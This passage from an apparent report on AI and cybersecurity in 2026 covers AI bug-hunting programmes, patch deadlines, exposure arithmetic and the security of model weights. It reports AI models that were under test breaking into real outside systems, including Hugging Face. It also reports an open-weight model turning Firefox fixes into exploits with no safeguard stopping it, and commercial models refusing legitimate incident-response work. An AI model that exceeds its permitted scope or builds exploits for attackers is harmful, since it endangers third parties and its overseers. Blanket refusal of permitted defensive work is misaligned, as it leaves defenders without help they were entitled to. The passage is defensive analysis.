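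Britain's Government Cyber Unit used AI to examine 548 collections of government code in two pilots known as Project Dromos. Chapman (2026), in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*, reports 1,352 findings across 18 departments. One could have let an outsider run code on a government digital service. The government says it has fixed all the critical flaws and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 1,352. It is spending another £24 million to extend the work.

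| Programme | Found | Confirmed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source searches, to 2 November 2026 | 37,966 candidates | 6,009 of the 6,376 that outside firms reviewed | 629 |
| Glasswing partners and Anthropic, to 22 May 2026 | More than 10,000 rated high or critical | No overall figure | No overall figure |
| Mozilla with Mythos Preview, Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 | 271 |
| GPT-6 Cyber on Firefox | 81 new flaws | 81, all high severity | Mozilla has begun releasing fixes |
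| Project Dromos | 1,352 | No breakdown | All the critical ones |
| CodeMender, to October 2025 | No overall figure | No overall figure | 72 |

These rows count different things, so they cannot show which programme works best. An Anthropic "candidate" is any crash or suspected flaw that Claude reports, before anyone has checked it. The British government says it has fixed all the critical flaws among its 1,352 findings, but has not said how many there were.

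Organisations seem to fix flaws much faster in code they own. By 22 May, companies had used Claude Security, a tool that searches their code and proposes fixes, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. By then, Anthropic knew of 97 patches from its months of open-source work. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to ownership, since a company can change its own code at once, while an open-source fix usually waits for a volunteer. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

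### The load on open-source maintainers

Maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, have to read each report, decide whether the flaw is real, and write and release a fix. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded Anthropic's totals in May, so readers can see how the maintainers' queue has changed.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
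|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported and not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports that led to a patch doubled, but the queue tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month and received about 650 new reports. At that patching rate, clearing the queue would take almost four years even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The true figures are probably somewhat better, because Anthropic may miss patches released without a public notice. Even so, by May several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

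Critics read the same data more harshly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwhelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, and Poireault (2026) repeated that number in the trade press in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its article with an advertisement for its products. Cornelißen traced the discrepancy between 217 and 629 fixes to two ways of counting. The smaller number covers entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public record, while the larger includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. The larger number is the better measure of progress, though neither measures how many users have installed the fixes.

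Anthropic's count of duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the rise reflects a correction to its records. VulnCheck also takes the rise as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, but the definition doesn't support that reading. Anthropic says it had already reported many of these duplicates to maintainers, so some of them probably spent time on the same flaw twice.

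VulnCheck's argument about the quality of the reports is stronger. Anthropic's true-positive rate of 94.2% (the share of findings that turn out to be real flaws) covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms have reviewed. It also counts flaws that maintainers will probably never fix, for instance because attackers can hardly reach the code. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without that outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

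Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data transfer tool curl, said in May that hours of checking had reduced five "confirmed" Mythos findings to one low-severity flaw. VulnCheck says curl later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic, confirmed six as low severity and had nine still to assess. On those figures, 24% of the assessed reports described real vulnerabilities. The share may be higher for other projects, because experts have already searched curl's code for years.

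Models also tend to overrate the severity of flaws. According to Anthropic's May figures, outside reviewers judged 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved the rating. A maintainer who works through reports in the order of the model's ratings will spend much of their time on less urgent flaws.

VulnCheck argues that the danger is exaggerated, because attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 officially catalogued vulnerabilities that it credits Anthropic with finding. That could mean either that the flaws are of little use to attackers or that defenders found and fixed them in time. It would be worth watching how many of the unpatched flaws attackers use once open-weight models can find them too.

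Cornelißen's own project suggests that sending fewer, better reports may work well. It found 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, checked each one and supplied evidence that maintainers could reproduce, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The difference in scale makes the comparison unfair to Anthropic, and Cornelißen is promoting the project. Still, the project supports a reasonable rule that organisations running AI searches on other people's code should report a flaw only after a person has reproduced it, and should include a proposed fix where possible.

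Anthropic has followed the usual convention of giving software maintainers about 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details, but it plans to cut this to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws in January 2027. A shorter period encourages faster fixes and leaves attackers less time to find the same flaw independently. But if a maintainer cannot fix a flaw in time, attackers will be able to read about it before a fix exists.

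### Who gets the strongest models

In May, Anthropic said it was keeping Mythos Preview from the public because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It argued that if someone released a similar model without such safeguards, almost anyone could exploit flawed software more cheaply. Glasswing was meant to give important defenders a head start.

This caution hinders defenders outside such programmes. By August, many of them were facing high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

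The clearest example comes from Hugging Face, whose staff had to reconstruct the July break-in from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent the material to commercial models, but it contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. The team then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers and did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

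The weak safeguards that make GLM-5.2 attractive to criminals also made it usable in an emergency. Hugging Face hosts many open-weight models, so it has an interest in showing their value. But it said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised organisations to choose and test, before an incident, a capable model that runs on their own computers.

The developers have responded by checking who users are and relaxing restrictions for those who pass. OpenAI began doing this in February (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026), and says it wants safeguards to strengthen as models become more capable, with ways for legitimate defenders to get access. Its Daybreak programme now has two levels. According to The Hacker News (2026), Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models with fewer restrictions for work such as incident response, and Daybreak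 Red gives access to the specialised Cyber models. OpenAI is also offering defenders $1 billion in credits (*Daybreak*). Anthropic merged Glasswing and its verification programme into three levels of access in October, according to Drew Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (2026).

Vetting would probably have solved Hugging Face's problem if the company had already had approval at the right level. It helps much less when an organisation applies in the middle of an attack, or when a small clinic has no security staff to apply. It also makes approved accounts a target. Attackers already steal keys to ordinary AI services, and a key to a less restricted model would be more valuable.

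Restricting a model helps defenders only until attackers have an equivalent. Glasswing began in April, and by the end of September the open-weight GLM-5.3 had roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. A month later, maintainers were known to have patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Glasswing's partners may have used the time much better in their own products, but in open-source software most of that time passed before the fixes arrived.

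An organisation can prepare for both kinds of access at little cost. It can apply to a vetting programme now, or ask whether its security supplier has approval. It can also test a hosted model and a locally run open-weight model on the log of an old incident, comparing what each refuses, what it misses and how long it takes. The local model should run on computers that an intruder in the main network cannot reach, since the organisation may need it when that network is unsafe.

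## Setting deadlines for patching and reducing exposure

Most organisations buy their software, so they benefit from AI-assisted searches for flaws only when they install the fixes. They can also reduce the number of systems that need urgent fixes. Government agencies published a lot of advice on both in 2026, much of it repeating what they had said for years. An organisation with a limited budget has to work out what has changed, how fast it needs to patch, and what to do first.

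### Old advice with shorter deadlines

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result on 1 December 2026, the day AISI published it. According to KBY Technologies, the agency said that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date. It gave technical teams three priorities, in this order:

1. Remove internet access from every system that doesn't need it. Patch the remaining internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)" and monitor them continuously.
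2. Replace or disconnect old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor. Until then, assume that an attacker may already control them.
3. Strengthen everything else with safer sign-in methods, tested backups and practice in responding to incidents.

Most of these measures were already official advice. In May, the NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) told organisations to prepare for a rush of updates as software makers correct decades of neglected flaws. Computer Weekly reported that the agency wanted them to deal with internet-facing systems first. It also recommended automatic updates and "hot patching", which installs a fix without a restart, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. In June, the Five Eyes alliance recommended five actions, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya lists in full in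 its briefing *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026).

| Measure | Advice by June 2026 | What the December advice adds |
|---|---|---|
| Internet exposure | Question whether each system needs to be exposed | Move many systems behind a central sign-in service or a VPN, an encrypted entrance for remote staff |
| Patching | Faster, more often, and automatic where possible | Hours instead of days for internet-facing systems |
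| Unsupported systems | Replace them or restore support | Assume that exposed ones may already be compromised |
| Accounts | Strong authentication and regular reviews of permissions | Passkeys where possible |
| Recovery | Test response plans and assume that break-ins will happen | Little change |
| Accepted risks | Not among the five actions | Review decisions based on old risk analyses |

The last row is easy to overlook. A company may have decided in 2024 to leave an old server online because few attackers had the skill to exploit it. That judgement about attackers is no longer safe, even if the server has not changed.

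AI agents also make the old advice more urgent because they search thoroughly. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the NCSC's November guidance on such attacks (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), warns that an agent can find in minutes a forgotten access key that might have gone unnoticed for years. Small organisations could once hope that nobody would look closely at their systems, but that hope is now a poor basis for planning because agents are cheap enough to run against thousands of such organisations.

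### The three-day rule in the United States

The clearest official deadlines come from CISA, the US agency that oversees the security of civilian federal networks. CISA (2026) issued a directive on 10 June that requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer lower-risk ones. The deadline depends on four questions:

- Can people reach the affected system from the internet?
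- Is the flaw on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers already use?
- Can an attacker automate the exploit?
- Would the exploit give the attacker complete control of the system, or only partial control?

According to CyberScoop, an agency has three days to fix a flaw that meets all four high-risk criteria, and must also check whether someone has already broken in. *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026) reports that some flaws that attackers cannot exploit automatically also have a three-day limit, because they give attackers complete control. The other deadlines are 14 days, 60 days and the next system upgrade. The usual limit for flaws on CISA's list had been 14 to 21 days.

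The deadlines are counted in calendar days, including weekends. If no fix is available or the team cannot install it in time, the agency can disable the system or disconnect it from the internet (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the new deadlines in full.

Some agencies have already had to patch this fast. On Tuesday 27 October, Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported that they had until Thursday to patch flaws in PHP, a programming language used to build many websites. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that attackers were already exploiting the flaws, though the number of successful attacks was unclear.

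The directive does not bind private companies, but Rosanes (2026) says in *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise* that insurers may still use it as a benchmark. A company with cyber insurance should ask its insurer whether patching more slowly than the directive requires would affect a claim.

The chain of dental clinics described earlier installed the patch on day 55, although it had come out on day 27. If CISA had listed the flaw on day 27 and the clinics had followed its rule, they would have installed the patch or disconnected the server by day 30. The compulsory check for intruders might have helped them even more, because the first attacker was already inside.

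### Exploits for six versions of Firefox

The patch gap has two parts. The first runs from when a fix becomes publicly visible until the software's maker releases the update, and only the maker can shorten it. The second runs from the release until the organisation installs the update.

Epoch AI studied the first part in October 2026, in the Firefox experiment mentioned earlier. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's source code before it ships them to users, and it describes security fixes there as ordinary improvements. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines whether an attacker with modest skills could use an open-weight model to exploit the flaws these fixes reveal before users receive the update.

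The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, some simple tools, and only the information that was public when that version came out. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped and left it to work alone for up to 48 hours. An attempt succeeded if the model produced a web page that could steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* that GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions tested, which were all the versions current between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took about 12 hours, and computing cost about $1,000 per version. No provider's safeguards stopped the work, although the researchers had described it to the model as a security exercise.

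The result has several limits:

- The $1,000 does not include preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research as a whole, or about $17,000 per version. An attacker starting from nothing would also have to prepare, though only once.
- The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second flaw that nobody had published. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, and the researchers expect this to make similar attacks harder. However, the model found that flaw by itself in every attempt.
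- Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. The researchers do not treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger model might succeed.

Keeping source code private does not stop attackers from using AI to turn patches into exploits. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, without access to the source code, turned 8 of 21 patches for the core of Windows into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control. Epoch AI has not tested whether open-weight models can do the same. Anthropic also points out that an attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

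The Firefox exploits worked on fully updated browsers, which is the most important detail for a planner. New versions appeared about once a week and the model needed at most two days, so an attacker would have had about five days before the next one. During that time, a company that installed every update the day it came out would have been as exposed as any other.

Customers can still put pressure on suppliers by asking how long they usually take between publishing the code for a fix and releasing the update. The question matters most for routers and phones, where Cornelißen notes that updates often take weeks or months to arrive. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to ship them sooner.

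### Counting exposure in machine-days

A patching deadline reduces the number of machines still vulnerable once an exploit exists. One measure of this exposure is the machine-day, which is one machine left vulnerable for one day.

Suppose a company has N machines and patches them at an even rate over D days after the update's release. If an exploit appears on day t, the exposure from then on is

N × (D − t)² / (2D)

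If 1,000 machines are patched at a steady rate over 14 days, 286 are still unpatched on day 10. An exploit that appears that day leads to about 570 machine-days of exposure before the rollout ends. If the exploit appears on day 1, 929 machines are unpatched and the exposure is about 6,040 machine-days. Finishing the rollout in three days instead of 14 cuts that to about 670.

If an exploit appears s days before the release, as in the Firefox study, every machine is vulnerable for those days as well, and the exposure is

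N × (s + D/2)

The table gives the results for 1,000 machines.

| Length of rollout | Exploit 5 days before release | Exploit on day 1 | Exploit on day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12,000 | 6,040 | 570 |
| 7 days | 8,500 | 2,570 | 0 |
| 3 days | 6,500 | 670 | 0 |
| 1 day | 5,500 | 0 | 0 |

A 14-day rollout was reasonable when exploits took weeks to develop, but it now leaves a company badly exposed. A three-day rollout removes most of that exposure if the exploit appears after the patch's release. If the exploit appears before the release, even an instant rollout leaves 5,000 machine-days of exposure, during which the company depends on its other defences.

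Real rollouts are rarely even. Suppose the company patches 950 machines in three days but forgets 50 laptops until day 60. If an exploit appears on day 1, the 950 machines contribute about 630 machine-days of exposure and the 50 laptops contribute 2,950. The company could report that it had patched 95% of its machines on time, but the other 5% would account for more than four-fifths of its exposure. A useful report therefore includes the date of the last installation and the number of machines still unpatched.

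The order of patching also affects exposure. If 50 of the 1,000 machines face the internet and the company patches in random order over 14 days, those 50 contribute about 300 machine-days of exposure when an exploit appears on day 1. If the company patches them first, at the same rate of 71 machines a day, it finishes them within the first day and they contribute none. To do this, the company needs only a list of which machines face the internet.

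Machine-days measure attackers' opportunity but do not predict break-ins. A public web server is in more danger each day than a laptop that can be attacked only if its user opens a malicious page, and some machines hold far more valuable data than others. The measure works best for comparing two schedules for the same group of machines.

### A deadline for each kind of system

The NCSC's "hours" and CISA's three days apply to the most dangerous cases, and few organisations could patch everything that quickly. The schedule below shows one way an organisation of ordinary size could combine the two.

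| System and flaw | Deadline after the fix is released | If the team cannot meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Internet-facing, with a serious flaw | 24 hours | Disconnect the system, and look for intruders before reconnecting it |
| Internet-facing, with a minor flaw | 3 days | Put it behind the VPN |
| Browsers and office computers | 3 days, automatically | Block late machines from important systems |
| Internal servers | 14 days, or 3 if attackers already use the flaw | Limit which machines can reach them |
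| Low-risk flaws elsewhere | Next planned upgrade | Record who accepted the risk, and when to review it |

The deadline should run from the release of the fix, not from the day the organisation's scan finds the flaw. If the scan runs once a week, it finds a new flaw three and a half days late on average, which is longer than the three-day limit.

Someone also needs the authority to disconnect a system at night. If the only person who can approve taking a customer website offline is a director who is asleep, the organisation will often miss a 24-hour deadline for non-technical reasons.

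Many experts would rather choose carefully which flaws to patch than patch everything faster. ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery* counts more than 48,000 new vulnerabilities in 2025, or over 130 a day, which is too many for any security team to assess. But a single update can fix many of them. Horne, the NCSC's chief, said in November that major suppliers were fixing hundreds at a time and that Linux developers had patched more than a thousand in a month, as Martin reported. For browsers and office computers, installing every update automatically is usually less work than deciding which ones matter. Selection is more useful for servers, because the team has to test each update before installing it.

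### Six measures in order

The first measures in the table protect against the widest range of flaws for their cost, while the later ones limit the damage when prevention fails. An organisation can start several at once, and should use the order to decide which to fund and staff first.

| Measure | Main cost | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove systems from the internet | Less convenient remote work, and time spent finding out who uses each system | An outside scan finds systems that are not on the list, or "temporary" exceptions are months old |
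| 2. Patch faster | Faulty updates, and staff on call at weekends | The same machines miss every deadline, or staff postpone updates after a bad one |
| 3. Replace unsupported equipment | Usually the largest bill | The replacement date keeps moving |
| 4. Limit accounts and divide the network | Months of work, extra sign-ins and broken connections between programs | An ordinary laptop can reach the backup server |
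| 5. Automate detection and the first response | Subscriptions, false alarms and some needless disconnections | Nobody notices a practice attack at night |
| 6. Rehearse recovery | Staff time and planned downtime | Restored data is incomplete, or recovery takes longer than the organisation can work without it |

Removing a system from the internet comes first because it also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. The dental clinics' patient form has to stay public, but the page where staff manage the form can be taken offline. New Zealand's NCSC, which is separate from the British agency of the same name, specifically recommends taking administrators' login pages and old systems offline. A company that removes 20 of its 50 internet-facing systems may also avoid up to 40% of its emergency patching. However, the VPN or sign-in service in front of the remaining systems becomes a very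 attractive target, so its patches need the shortest deadline.

Faster patching increases the damage that a faulty update can do. If a company installs an update on all 1,000 of its computers at once and the update stops them from starting, 1,000 people cannot work. Trying it on 50 machines for a day first limits the fault to 50 people. The wait adds 950 machine-days of exposure if an exploit already exists, but little or no exposure if none appears before the rollout ends. A one-day trial therefore makes sense for routine updates, shortened to an hour or two when attackers are already using the flaw. The team also needs a tested way to undo an update.

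New Zealand's NCSC suggests that senior leaders ask how their organisation would cope if it had to patch more often. Managers can run a simple test before the new deadlines take effect by installing one ordinary month's updates under them and recording what breaks and who has to work late.

Equipment that no longer receives updates will stay vulnerable however good the patching process is. Security devices can lose support too, as SonicWall's Gen 6 firewalls have, according to KBY Technologies. Since a firewall usually faces the internet, replacing an unsupported one is more urgent than replacing an unsupported printer. An organisation that cannot afford to replace everything this year should first replace the equipment that outsiders can reach, and then whatever can reach the most important data.

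The fourth measure is to plan for an attacker getting in anyway. Administrators should do administrative work from a separate account that cannot read email or browse the web. Passkeys help because they replace passwords with a secret stored on a device, so an attacker cannot trick someone into typing it into a fake website. When dividing the network, it seems best to separate the backups and the administrators' computers first, because an attacker who controls those can take over or destroy nearly everything else.

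Dividing a network into parts will not by itself stop a capable model. AISI had divided Zero Energy into three parts, and GPT-6.2 Astra still took it over, but the median run lasted more than 15 hours. Barriers inside a network are most valuable when they give defenders time to notice an attack and respond.

That time may be short, since some ARTEX attacks reached privileged accounts in under three hours. A company without night staff can pay an outside monitoring service, or let software take a few easily reversed actions on its own. According to Martin, the NCSC warns that future attack tools may be harder to detect. Good detection now is therefore not a reason for an organisation to cut its spending on the fourth and sixth measures.

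A team rehearsing recovery should assume that the attacker has administrator rights, because many backup systems survive a broken disk but not an intruder who signs in and deletes the copies. The team should restore a complete service, such as payroll or appointments, on clean machines and time the work. They should also check that the instructions and telephone numbers they need are not stored on the systems being restored.

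### Hospitals and industrial plants

Three-day deadlines are often impossible for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. A hospital may need the manufacturer's approval before it changes the software on a scanner, and a chemical plant may only be able to install updates during a yearly shutdown. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Five Eyes agencies warned that delays are especially risky for systems with long update cycles.

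Suppose a hospital has 40 scanners and must wait 90 days for the manufacturer to approve a fix. If an exploit appears on day 1, the scanners accumulate 3,560 machine-days of exposure, more than five times the total for 1,000 office computers patched at a steady rate over three days. The hospital cannot shorten the wait, so it has to make the scanners harder to reach over the network.

A hospital scanner usually needs to do little more than send images to an archive and receive a list of patients. If the hospital blocks all other connections, an attacker first has to take over one of the few computers that can still reach the scanners. The hospital can patch those computers within a day or two, even though it cannot patch the scanners. It should also turn off the manufacturer's remote connection except during maintenance, because an attacker could use a permanently open connection to bypass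 those computers.

Hospitals and industrial plants need to take more care with CISA's fallback of disconnecting a vulnerable system, because losing a scanner or a control system may do more harm than the flaw. Engineers and clinical staff should decide beforehand which connections they can cut safely and for how long. A plant might be able to run for a week without its link to the office network but only an hour without its control room. A hospital needs paper procedures for its most urgent services, and its staff need to have practised them.

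When a hospital next buys equipment, its contract could require the manufacturer to test security updates within, say, 14 days and to support the equipment for its whole working life. This may raise the price, and a small hospital has little bargaining power by itself, so joint purchasing would help. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for long-standing weaknesses in British organisations. That criticism is fair when an organisation keeps unsupported office servers, but less fair when a public hospital has to choose between a new scanner and more nurses.

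Attackers without much specialist knowledge may still be a serious threat to plants that cannot patch quickly. They can get most of the way to industrial equipment through ordinary office computers, and Mythos Preview has already completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial site. Separating the office network from the equipment is therefore probably the best single investment for these plants.

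### Do basic measures matter more than AI-specific ones?

One objection to a special plan for AI is that organisations are still failing at basic security. According to Martin, the NCSC said in November that established good practice would stop almost all the AI-assisted attacks it had observed.

Even very capable models use simple methods to get into systems when those methods work. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests. In most cases they used basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, according to Martin.

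The objection is right about what organisations should buy. All six measures above would have made sense before large language models existed, and an organisation that hasn't switched on multi-factor authentication should do that before it spends money on AI security products. An AI tool that finds more flaws can be wasted on a team that is already behind with its patches. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* reports similar advice from the NCSC, which says such tools work only if an organisation has the staff and processes to handle their findings.

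But the objection gives little guidance on speed. A company that took 14 days to install patches could reasonably claim to follow best practice in 2024, but in 2027 the same schedule could leave it with nine times the exposure of a three-day rollout. The NCSC's statement also covers only the attacks the NCSC has seen so far. The Firefox study shows that an attack on a fully updated program is now cheap, so prompt patching alone will leave an organisation vulnerable to some attacks.

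Information about AI is most useful for setting deadlines, deciding which work is urgent, and choosing when to review the plan. Little of this requires a new product. It mostly takes staff time, so it is hardest for small organisations that have nobody available to do it.

### A one-year plan with review triggers

The sample plan below is for an organisation with about 1,000 computers and a small security team. It puts the quickest measures in the first quarter because an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra could arrive between February and April 2027.

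| Period in 2027 | Work | Test of completion |
|---|---|---|
| January | List every internet-facing system and its owner, disconnect those that nobody needs, and replace the old risk analysis | An outside scan finds nothing missing from the list |
| January | Restore one important service from backup | The service works on clean machines |
| February to March | Introduce the new patching deadlines, and passkeys for administrators and remote staff | The team can explain every machine that missed the deadline |
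| April to June | Replace or isolate unsupported internet-facing equipment, and automate the first response at night | The organisation contains a practice attack within an hour at 3 a.m. |
| July to September | Finish separating backups and administrators' computers from the rest of the network | A tester with an ordinary laptop cannot reach either |
| October to December | Rehearse the loss of the whole network, and budget for the remaining old equipment | Main services return before staff run out of workable alternatives |

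Planning for the separated network has to start in January because it is the slowest technical work. The list of systems can also record what encryption each one uses, which will save time when the organisation has to replace that encryption.

The organisation also needs specific triggers for reviewing the plan early. A good trigger includes a named test, a result and an action. "Open models are catching up" is too vague, because managers can argue for months about whether it has happened.

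| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| An open-weight model takes over Zero Energy at least once | Assume that criminals can do the same on an unmonitored network, and bring night-time detection and response forward |
| An open-weight model exploits unreleased fixes in Chrome or in Firefox 159 or later | Limit what office browsers can reach, and use a separate computer for sensitive work |
| A model takes over a hardened range while defenders are trying to stop it | Move money from detection to network division and recovery |
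| The NCSC or the FBI reports that attacking agents have become hard to detect | Search for intruders on a fixed schedule, without waiting for alerts |
| Attackers exploit a flaw in the organisation's own software within a day of the fix | Cut the 24-hour deadline, or take that system off the internet |
| The team misses its own deadlines two months in a row | Remove more systems from the internet before asking staff to work faster |

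One event that could plausibly trigger a shorter patching deadline has already happened. Suppose that in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a company had decided to shorten its deadline for browser updates as soon as an open-weight model could build exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues reported on 29 September that GLM-5.3 had reached this level, so the company would have had a month before Epoch AI published its Firefox results. That would have been enough time to change an update setting, but not to replace its firewalls.

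The weights of GLM-5.3 had been public since August, so attackers could use the model for weeks before that report appeared. Most triggers based on tests will have the same delay. A planner who needs more warning can start checking for results on the day a strong open-weight model comes out, or start the work before any trigger fires. A closed model's result gives earlier notice, as long as open-weight models still trail by the several months that AISI and Barry measured. The Zero Energy result of December 2026 gives such notice, so work that takes more than a few months should start now.

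## Securing the developers' own systems

A plan that relies on several months' notice before criminals get a model like Astra also relies on nobody stealing it, so developers have to protect their models from theft. They also have to keep their models from attacking other people's computers. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not discover that its models were responsible until a week after the intrusion ended. Organisations that run AI agents face the same problem on a smaller scale.

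### What a thief gets from copied weights

Model weights are files that are expensive to produce but can be copied for almost nothing. A thief with a copy can avoid the developer's refusals and monitoring, just as the user of an open-weight model can. The developer has no way to disable a stolen model, as it could disable a stolen password by replacing it.

A thief needs many expensive chips to run a frontier model at scale, so stolen weights are most useful to a government or a large company. Either could also use them to speed up its own AI research. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that the theft of an automated AI researcher would wipe out the American lead just when developers needed to use that lead to work on safety.

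The size of the files helps defenders somewhat. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them in a little over two hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, copying them takes more than nine days, which gives staff time to notice. The limit fails if the thief can switch it off or carry a disk out of the building.

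An outsider can also get much of a model's value without its weights, in ways that strong protection for the weight files would not prevent. One way is distillation. In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI accused Chinese AI companies of using it, according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026). In April, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and were using its models for their own purposes. They could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any weights.

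### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for the security of model weights ranks developers by the attackers they could probably stop. The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, a US research institute with long ties to national security.

| Level | Attackers that the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts |
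| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers |

Because the levels refer to attackers, a developer's level can fall even if its defences stay the same. A criminal syndicate with a model as good as Astra is a stronger opponent than the syndicates of 2024, so defences that met level 3 then may no longer do so.

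RAND did not think developers could reach the top of the scale alone. Anthropic's announcement of its February 2026 policy, reproduced in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, cites RAND's view that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and will need help from the national security community.

### The level reached and the level needed

Anthropic has described its security target in the most detail. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security, designed to protect the model's weights from attackers who don't work for a state. That month it also narrowed the standard by excluding all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state from the attackers it covers. Previously, a footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

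The February 2026 policy partly reversed this. According to thezvi, it requires protection against insiders and recommends RAND's level 4 for the whole industry. This is weaker than a commitment, and Anthropic has not reached that level. In its August risk report, Anthropic said its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It said that sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of zero-days were outside the scope of its current defences, and that no other frontier developer met the standard either.

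OpenAI has published less about its RAND security level. On 7 August, when it could no longer rule out a Critical rating for Astra, it announced better protection and encryption for the weights of its more capable models, but did not name a level.

The *Financial Times* reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Reuters could not confirm the newspaper's account. The dispute matters less than it seems, because Anthropic had already conceded the main point about state attackers in its risk report.

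Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, considers level 3 far too low against a state like China. Rosen wants improvements such as cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly, and giving employees less access. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, notes that these measures could slow the development of new models. The possible delay helps to explain why a developer in a race might put them off. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require developers to do more.

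Harjas goes further and argues that American developers should not build more advanced models until they can withstand an attack by a state. The evidence includes a break-in at OpenAI in July 2026, when a security start-up called Hacktron took control of two employees' accounts. The break-in is worrying, but it doesn't show that a state could "easily" take the weights, which should have further protection. The argument also depends on rivals being far enough behind that they need to steal. If a rival could build a similar model within months, American developers who paused would lose much of the lead that the pause was meant to protect.

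Even modest risks add up across developers and years, because a thief needs to succeed only once. If three companies each had a 10% chance of losing a frontier model's weights in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 27% in one year and 61% over three. The 10% is invented, because nobody has published a reliable estimate. The way these risks add up gives likely targets of a state another reason to plan for no delay.

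The public might not hear about the theft of a model's weights for some time. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law that would class such a theft as a "critical safety incident". If such a law required prompt public notice, a planner could bring security work forward when a theft was announced.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

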